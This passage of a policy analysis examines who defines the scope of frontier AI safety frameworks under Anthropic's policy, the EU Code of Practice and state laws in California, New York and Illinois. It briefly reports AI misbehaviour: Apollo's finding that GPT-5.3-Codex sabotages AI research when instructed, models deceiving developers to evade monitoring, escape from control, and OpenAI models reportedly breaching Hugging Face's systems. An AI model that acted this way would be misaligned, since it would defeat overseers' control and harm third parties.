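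Accountability requires an actor to justify its conduct to a particular forum afterwards. Consultation before a decision therefore does not count, and publishing information is not enough, because there may be no such forum that examines it. The consequences for the actor can be informal, such as bad publicity, and may come from someone other than the forum.

The argument from accountability is that anyone who exposes others to serious danger should have to answer to an independent body. This accountability is weaker when a developer defines the scope of its own commitments, because a body that judges the developer only by the developer's framework can identify broken commitments but not risks the framework should have covered. A proper test therefore has to establish who can hold the company to account for leaving a risk out. Anthropic is a useful case because its policy describes its internal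 checks in detail.

Anthropic's directors can question the executives who propose a change to the policy, and can reject the change. They also receive quarterly updates on reported breaches. This meets most of Bovens's conditions for accountability, but only within the company, because the board is part of the organisation that should be answering to outsiders.

The company regularly briefs the Trust's trustees on its risk reports, so they can question the scope and form a judgement. But they cannot veto amendments, and the Trust would have to use its wider role in running the company to impose any stronger sanction.

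Anthropic promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are valuable, but the reporting process covers only breaches. An engineer who thinks the policy should include cyberattacks has no breach to report and must rely on persuasion or public criticism.

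About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check excludes "substantive outcomes". The outside reviewers of its risk reports have more freedom. Each report must explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so the reviewers can question and judge at least part of the scope, but they can penalize the company only by damaging its reputation.

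*Customers.* A customer can switch to another developer, which may hurt the first one more than any critical report. But the policy gives customers no right to an explanation when a risk is left out, and their interests may differ from those of bystanders. A company that wants fewer restrictions on the model it buys may even favor a developer whose policy covers fewer risks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that large users such as hospitals and banks could keep records of the decisions that frontier systems affect. It also argues that investment trustees who ignore a publicly named risk will not be able to claim later that nobody knew about it.

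Bovens counts the media among the informal forums to which public officials answer. When the European commissioner Edith Cresson faced allegations of nepotism, the publicity destroyed her image and career, and she also had to appear in court. Journalists can also damage a company's reputation, but the company can refuse to answer their questions, and they seldom learn about decisions on in-house models.

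Anthropic's board can change the policy's scope but is not part of an independent public body. The outsiders who can criticise the scope have no formal power to change it. So unless a law gives them that power, nobody outside the company fully passes Bovens's test for a risk the policy leaves out.

The best reply is that several weak forums may be strong together. Willems and colleagues argue that there may be more ways to hold power to account than people often assume, because one forum can make up for the failings of another. Bovens also allows for this. Audit offices can expose waste but usually cannot force anyone to stop it, so they rely on parliament to press the responsible minister. *Who Can Say No?* likewise favours several partly independent centres of control that monitor one another.

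In the same way, METR can find a weakness in a risk report, journalists can publicise it, and investors or employees can then press the company to act. But the parliamentary version works because parliament has power over a minister, whereas under a purely voluntary framework the company's own board makes the final decision. It is also hard, as Black points out, to blame an enforcer for rules it did not write. Nobody could fairly blame METR for a danger that Anthropic's policy left out.

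*Who Can Say No?* proposes that developers start by publishing a map of who controls what and a register of their decisions. This would help every forum ask better questions while revealing few technical secrets. But it would provide only transparency, and on Bovens's account somebody must also be able to act on what is revealed.

### How much should "safety" cover?

Even an independent forum would have to decide which harms count as safety issues. Most frameworks now focus on catastrophes such as biological weapons attacks. In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, challenged this focus in the *Science* article "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach to safety and wanted researchers to study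 AI as part of the wider social systems in which people use it.

A hypothetical case shows what a narrow approach can miss. A government office uses a model to rank applications for disability benefits, and the model gives lower scores to people who describe their condition in unusual words, so thousands wait months longer for money they need. The model has no dangerous knowledge of pathogens and cannot attack a network, so it crosses no capability threshold. The harm also depends on how the office uses the scores and whether applicants can appeal, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

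Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* shows that official documents have used "safety" in different ways. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under safety and called for independent audits, while California's Senate Bill 1047 focused on catastrophic harm. The broader meaning predates recent criticism of AI companies. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, safety engineers have long studied technical systems together with the people and institutions around them.

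The main argument for a narrow scope is that it makes firm commitments possible. A developer might credibly promise to hold back a model that could help novices make biological weapons, but it could hardly promise the same for every model that sometimes treats people unfairly, because it would probably never release anything. If one promise had to cover both harms, the developer would probably weaken it. Anthropic gives a related reason for concentrating on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

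How strict a risk limit is depends partly on how many dangers it covers, as an example from Koessler and colleagues shows. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90.

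Suppose a developer used the same figures, allowing a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers. If it added three more dangers but kept the total at 90 in a million, it would have to cut each limit to 15, making every commitment harder to keep. The extra dangers would have no limit if the developer left them out, and the real total could then be well above 90. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that, other things being equal, a threshold that covers fewer dangers should be stricter.

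A narrow scope has not always made commitments firm, either. Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks from the start but still dropped its central promise in 2026. None of its main reasons was that the policy covered too many kinds of harm.

The two camps may also have more in common than their dispute suggests. Stanford University brought them together at a workshop in November 2023 (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Curtis, Iyer and colleagues later found significant overlap in the outcomes that people with different views wanted from AI (*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, 2025). Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI now support policy approaches that cover additional risks.

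Much of the conflict disappears if different harms trigger different duties. A developer could commit to halting automatically only for the gravest risks. For discrimination, it could be required to test for unequal results, publish its findings and give affected people a way to complain. OpenAI moved a little in this direction when it widened its release rules after an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Someone would still have to decide which duty each harm should trigger, and the people waiting for their benefits might rank the harms differently from the company's engineers.

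## How do laws and official codes define the scope?

Legislators in California and Europe have begun to decide questions of scope that developers once decided alone, and they have reached different answers. California's law on frontier AI covers only risks of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, so it would not help the people in the last example, whose disability benefits came months late. European rules require developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, so they might help these people.

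The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's main duties start a year later.

### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

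Companies would find that definition hard to apply on its own. The Act therefore presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. A provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) can contest the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

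In a July 2025 statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the figure, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. They also wanted it to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

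The Commission can therefore change which models the rules cover without a new law. But the experts wanted it to use this power mainly to keep the number of covered models small, so an outside body that can amend the scope will not necessarily widen it.

### Named risks and the search for others

The Act requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice describes in detail how they can do so. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code's safety chapter after several rounds of comments from providers and civil society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

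Signatories to the Code must assess four risks for every covered model: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An example framework that METR based on the Code's third draft lists the same four. Signatories must assess these risks even if they have dropped them from their own frameworks. OpenAI dropped persuasion, but the Code requires an assessment of harmful manipulation. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, but the Code covers all CBRN weapons.

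A signatory must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list. It starts from broad types of harm, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. It then lists the risks its model could pose, using what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. After analysing the nature and sources of each risk, the signatory decides which ones are systemic.

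Few developers commit to such a search in their own frameworks, so this procedure fills a gap. The AI Office can also use it to alert a provider to a danger. But the provider still decides whether the risks it finds are systemic. For example, it could consider whether its model would rank benefit claims unfairly and conclude that the harm was too limited to qualify.

### Who decides what is acceptable in the EU

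For each risk, the provider defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capability. It must be possible to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and at least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the fixed list, the provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

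When applying these criteria, the provider must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss some of its abilities, or users defeat its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues do not put a number on the margin or on acceptable risk. One company could accept a 10 percent chance that a model would enable a given attack while another accepted 1 percent, and each could try to justify its figure under the same text.

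The Code sets much stricter rules for what follows the assessment. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risks. Unlike Anthropic's promises to delay development, this rule does not depend on what competitors do. But a provider with lax criteria for acceptable risk could easily satisfy it.

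The Code is less definite about in-house models. It expects providers to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each provider chooses these points, which it may define by time, computation, stage of development or other measures, and justifies them in its framework. It must carry out the full assessment at least before putting a model on the market, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the same applies before a significant update. If the Act applied to the hypothetical company's improved model, the company would need trigger points for testing it during development, but it could set them so far apart that the extra training reached none of them.

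One part of the scope changes without an amendment. Signatories must protect their models against theft, except for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Each stronger open model can therefore exempt some weaker closed models from the security rules. This makes sense if a thief could download a better model for free. However, two models may have different strengths, and Samwald and colleagues do not explain in that clause how to compare them.

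Providers can amend their own frameworks, but they must record how and why each version changed and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must also review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Before releasing a model, a provider must send the office a report that explains why it found the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification.

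Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Following the Code does not prove compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a provider had kept to its own framework and still broken the Act. A provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable is therefore not final, but regulators need enough skilled staff to challenge it, and in 2025 the Code's drafters thought the AI Office needed many more.

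### The companies California covers

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The first run alone is enough for the EU's presumption, but the model passes California's threshold only after the second, when the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶.

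Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Until then it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework. The clause on penalties also mentions only large developers.

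These tests are easy to apply because a company knows its revenue and roughly how much computation it has used, and a court could check both. They are a poor measure of danger, however, because a small company might train a dangerous model with less computation. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

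### California's definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk in California is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
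- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a developer that looked only for harm on OpenAI's scale could miss risks that the law covers.

The definition covers fewer kinds of harm than its figures suggest. On a plain reading, the clause on cyberattacks does not cover an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal closely directs the model, because a human is overseeing the model. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no such limit. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes gradual harm such as the effects of political manipulation or unfair decisions about benefits.

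The legislature explicitly excluded some other risks. A developer need not count information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, or a fall in share value. It also need not count harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model contributed materially.

### What developers decide under California's law

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and risks from in-house use. The law does not specify the thresholds. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers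 to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the company's own promises legally enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to write vague promises, because precise and demanding ones are easier to break. The law doesn't require a developer to halt a dangerous release unless the developer's own framework does.

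Developers also keep most of the power to amend their frameworks. They must review them every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's policy has been stricter on timing, since it guaranteed publication before any change took effect.

The law is more definite about what counts as a release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under this definition of deployment, Google would have struggled to argue in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no safety document because its release was "experimental", since anyone could use the model. But developers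 still decide when a model is substantially modified, and need only describe in their frameworks how they decide.

The law does not count in-house use as deployment, so the hypothetical company would not have to publish anything about its improved model before giving it to research staff. It would have to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, and how it reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, though the law does not define "extensively".

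Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A company that skipped the assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its framework. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of reporting duty gives companies a reason to assess less often or less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements for assessments.

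### Incidents and employees

The law specifies four kinds of incident that developers must report. The first three are theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

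Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer might not have to report the theft, even though the authorities would probably want to know before anyone used the weights. The developer first judges whether an incident qualifies, but members of the public can also submit reports.

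California law gives some employees a way to challenge what a framework leaves out, which Anthropic's own process for reporting breaches does not. The law protects staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of reportable incidents, and the danger must fit the law's definition. It would not cover, for example, an engineer worried about unfair decisions on benefits.

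### What the legislature took out

An earlier version of the bill would have given outsiders more control over scope. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators cut a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have let outsiders help judge whether developers complied. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Other concessions to the bill's opponents raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of in-house risks out of public reports.

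In place of the Attorney General's power, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a definition applies. The legislature then decides, which is slower than issuing a regulation but keeps an elected body in control of the scope, and that matters to the argument from legitimacy. The yearly review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the dangers covered may change less often than the companies covered.

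### New York's differences

New York nearly chose a different test for models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set the same computation threshold as California's law but also required computing costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it in December after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026 and replaced much of the text with California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the amended law as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The two states' definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a reportable incident now match.

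The main difference is who may add to the duties. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office can widen what developers must disclose without going back to the legislature, by requiring further reports or publications such as more information after an incident or copies of developers' frameworks. But the act does not expressly let it redefine catastrophic risk, set thresholds or reject a framework. From 2028, the office must also report every year and can recommend changes to any part of the act.

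New York also gives developers less time to report incidents and less control over their reporting schedule. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries on in-house use less often than every three months. A repeated violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million.

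A large developer must file a statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts rather than the safety of models, though the requirement to file first resembles a licence. The act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and, unlike California's law, has no section protecting whistleblowers.

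### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the kind of audit that California's legislature had dropped. New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it in negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The disclosure-statement requirement and whistleblower protections start a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

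The auditor and developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

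This gives an outsider a formal role in judging whether a developer has applied its framework. An auditor could also object if the framework omitted in-house use, because the act requires the framework to address it. But the act sets no test of whether the thresholds are sensible. If a developer sets its threshold for cyberattacks at nine successes in ten attempts and its model succeeds in six, an auditor could confirm that the developer followed its framework by applying no extra safeguards. Government inspectors at American meat plants had a similar problem.

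Illinois otherwise follows New York on the 72-hour deadline, the maximum penalties and the requirement that a state agency agree to any different schedule for summaries on in-house use. But the Illinois agency, which handles emergency management and homeland security, does not have the broad power to make rules that New York gives its agency. It must instead recommend any changes to the legislature in a yearly report starting in 2029.

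Illinois also leaves more room for federal rules than California and New York do. Those two states can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. In Illinois, a developer may comply with the whole act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. The federal reporting and audit requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Federal officials or Congress could therefore set the scope that applies in Illinois, although Congress has not yet passed such a law.

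### What the laws leave to developers

Other legislatures are considering similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Under the three enacted state laws, legislators choose which companies and broad risks are covered, while developers choose the thresholds and safeguards.

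Anthropic can leave cyberattacks out of its voluntary policy, but the framework that California requires must address autonomous cyberattacks that could cause a catastrophe. Under that law, Anthropic can still decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

European rules fit the pattern less closely. The Code lets providers set their own acceptance criteria, but it also requires a safety margin, a search for unlisted risks and a halt when a provider finds a risk unacceptable. The Commission can then examine the model for itself. None of the three states lets an official approve or reject a framework, a power that Ayres and Braithwaite considered essential when firms write their own rules. The Code has no formal approval step either, but the AI Office receives each framework unredacted, and the Commission has the legal power to act if it disagrees with the provider.

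The table shows who holds each power over the main parts of the scope.

| Part of the scope | Who writes it | Who applies it | Who amends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and models: EU | EU legislators, who presume systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Provider first; the Commission can designate models | The Commission can update the threshold |
| Companies and models: California, New York, Illinois | Legislatures, which chose 10²⁶ operations and, for the main duties, $500 million in revenue | Developer first; the state attorney general can sue large developers | Legislatures, with advice from state agencies |
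| Risks: EU | EU legislators set the broad definition; the Code's drafters named four risks; providers identify others | Provider; the Commission can check | EU legislators or future drafters of the Code; providers for the risks they add |
| Risks: the three states | Legislatures, in matching definitions of catastrophic risk | Developer; the attorney general can sue | Legislatures |
| Thresholds and safeguards: EU | Provider, within the Code's conditions | Provider; the Commission can evaluate the model | Provider, which must give the AI Office its reasons and an unredacted copy |
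| Thresholds and safeguards: the three states | Developer | Developer; in Illinois, an outside auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Developer, which must publish its reasons within 30 days |
| In-house use: EU | The Code's drafters require tests during development; providers choose the trigger points | Provider | Provider |
| In-house use: the three states | Legislatures require frameworks to address it; developers write the details | Developer, which sends summaries to a state agency | Developer; agencies in New York and Illinois must agree to a different reporting schedule |
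| Reportable incidents: the three states | Legislatures, in four matching categories | Developer first; state agencies review reports | Legislatures; New York's office can require additional information |

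## What changes in practice when the scope is set from outside?

Anthropic now keeps two safety documents, one that it calls voluntary and one that it wrote to satisfy the law, so readers can compare what the company promises when it sets the scope itself and when the law sets it. A dispute over an OpenAI model in February 2026 and recent revisions to other companies' frameworks provide further evidence. All of this evidence is early, because California's law has applied only since January 2026 and the European Commission has had enforcement powers only since August.

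### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, about two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. The company was the first major developer to set out a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considered best practice.

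The compliance framework covers more kinds of misuse than the voluntary policy. In December, Anthropic listed the framework's subjects as cyberattacks, all CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from it two months later. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was also listing harmful manipulation among the framework's risks, which then matched the four in the EU's Code of Practice. California's law does not mention manipulation, so Anthropic probably added it because of the European rules. However, the voluntary policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which is not on Anthropic's list for the compliance framework. The company was therefore applying the voluntary policy when it declared in November that it had met that threshold.

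The two documents also differ on how bad a harm must be. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk and leaves definitions such as California's to "separate compliance frameworks". Suppose a model could attack a payment network without human oversight and cause $2 billion in property damage. California's definition covers this risk because the damage exceeds $1 billion, so the compliance framework must address it. Under the voluntary policy, the model would cross no cyberattack threshold, and the damage would probably fall well short of destabilising global systems.

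Commitments that cover more are not necessarily more binding. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the case of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, and objects that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but sets no binding safeguards for them.

Security audits are a small example. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy called for audit plans, which the company expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample tests of its security controls and attacks by leading experts. Version 3.0 dropped that passage. The closest surviving text is in the compliance framework, where Anthropic describes its controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed",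 a description that a company could satisfy with much less work. However, California's Attorney General can enforce this shorter promise, while nobody had a clear legal power to enforce the longer one when Anthropic wrote it.

Gallagher's larger complaint is that keeping two documents let Anthropic drop its pause promise in February without weakening its legal commitments. In December, the company had praised California's law for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic explained its February decision at length, so it did not abandon the promise quietly. But the promise was in the document that the company had just described as voluntary, and the law did not prevent the change.

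The arrangement has a reasonable defence. A company that might have to justify every sentence in court would have reason to publish only what it was sure to achieve. A separate policy lets it publish more ambitious aims, such as the safety goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". The legal boundary between the documents is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that its voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so the Attorney General could argue that parts of it belong to the framework the company must legally follow.

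### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI had a single main framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out. The model was the first to reach the preset scores in all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

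At this level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misuse by outsiders and against misalignment in large-scale internal use. For outside users, the company had prepared automated monitors, penalties for suspicious accounts and an access programme for trusted security workers. For internal use, it had been monitoring its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing their activity afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that such reviews could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a report on internal safeguards, so whether it had kept its promise depended on whether the promise covered this model.

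The company argued in a note in the system card that it did not. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's ambiguous wording could suggest that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It reasoned that a model trying to escape or sabotage research would need to pursue a plan over time as well as break into systems.

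The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

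Even under its own reading, OpenAI still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI thought the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

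OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It also could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. Taking the same precaution with autonomy would have made the internal safeguards compulsory. It would also have been more burdensome for internal use, because OpenAI had adequate safeguards ready for outside users but not for its own staff.

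Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested what might go wrong inside OpenAI. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to try, with an average best score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but that it rarely deceived people on its own initiative. These results supported OpenAI's view that the immediate danger was low, but also showed why the internal safeguards might matter.

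The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, covered the dispute again in July and reported no ruling. By then OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face's systems, reportedly after working independently for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now.

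### Who interprets a company's own words

California's law makes a developer's promises enforceable but provides no body to decide what they mean before a model is released. The developer therefore acts on its own reading. If the Attorney General later disagrees and sues, a court would decide, perhaps long after the model had gone into use. Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

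A court interpreting a safety commitment could ask what the developer meant or what a reasonable reader would have understood. If the developer's private intention decided the matter, the developer could narrow any loosely worded promise by later explaining what it had meant. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. But a safety framework is not a contract, so a court might not apply that rule.

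The question of interpretation also affects whether OpenAI had to publish an amendment. California's law required the company to publish a modified framework and its reasons within 30 days if the note materially changed the framework's meaning, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. OpenAI promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions. In September, Zhu's collection still contained only two labelled versions of the framework, the later one from April 2025.

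Google faced a similar dispute a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe.

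Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update and gave it a separate model card. Gallagher inferred that the updated mode had already been running on the new model. The timing suggests this but does not prove it. The comparison may also overstate how much the underlying model had improved, because Deep Think spends more computation on each problem. Even so, at the time of the launch it was up to Google to decide whether the increase was "material".

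### The incentive to promise less

A precise promise can cost a company more than a vague one if it is binding. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had missed one of its own testing deadlines by three days. If a developer missed the same deadline after setting it in the framework that California now requires, its disclosure could become evidence of a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that had promised to test "regularly" would have no missed deadline to disclose, even if it tested on the same dates. Lawyers would therefore have reason to prefer the vaguer promise, although the precise one is more useful to the public.

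The fine may not be the main reason companies word their promises cautiously. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, which had a valuation of $730 billion. If a company can ignore the fine when deciding whether to break a promise, it can also ignore it when deciding how to word one. Bad publicity and the prospect of handing over internal documents in a lawsuit are probably stronger reasons for caution.

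Companies also have reasons unrelated to the law to weaken their promises. In July 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would easily discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it gave competition as its main reason. Critics of the law therefore need more evidence than the fact that promises weakened after it took effect.

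Zhu's comparison of 12 revisions by seven developers is the best available test. Six of the revisions came before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and six came after. For each commitment in an older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survived only in another document or in a list of recommendations. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, what triggered a duty or how strong the duty was.

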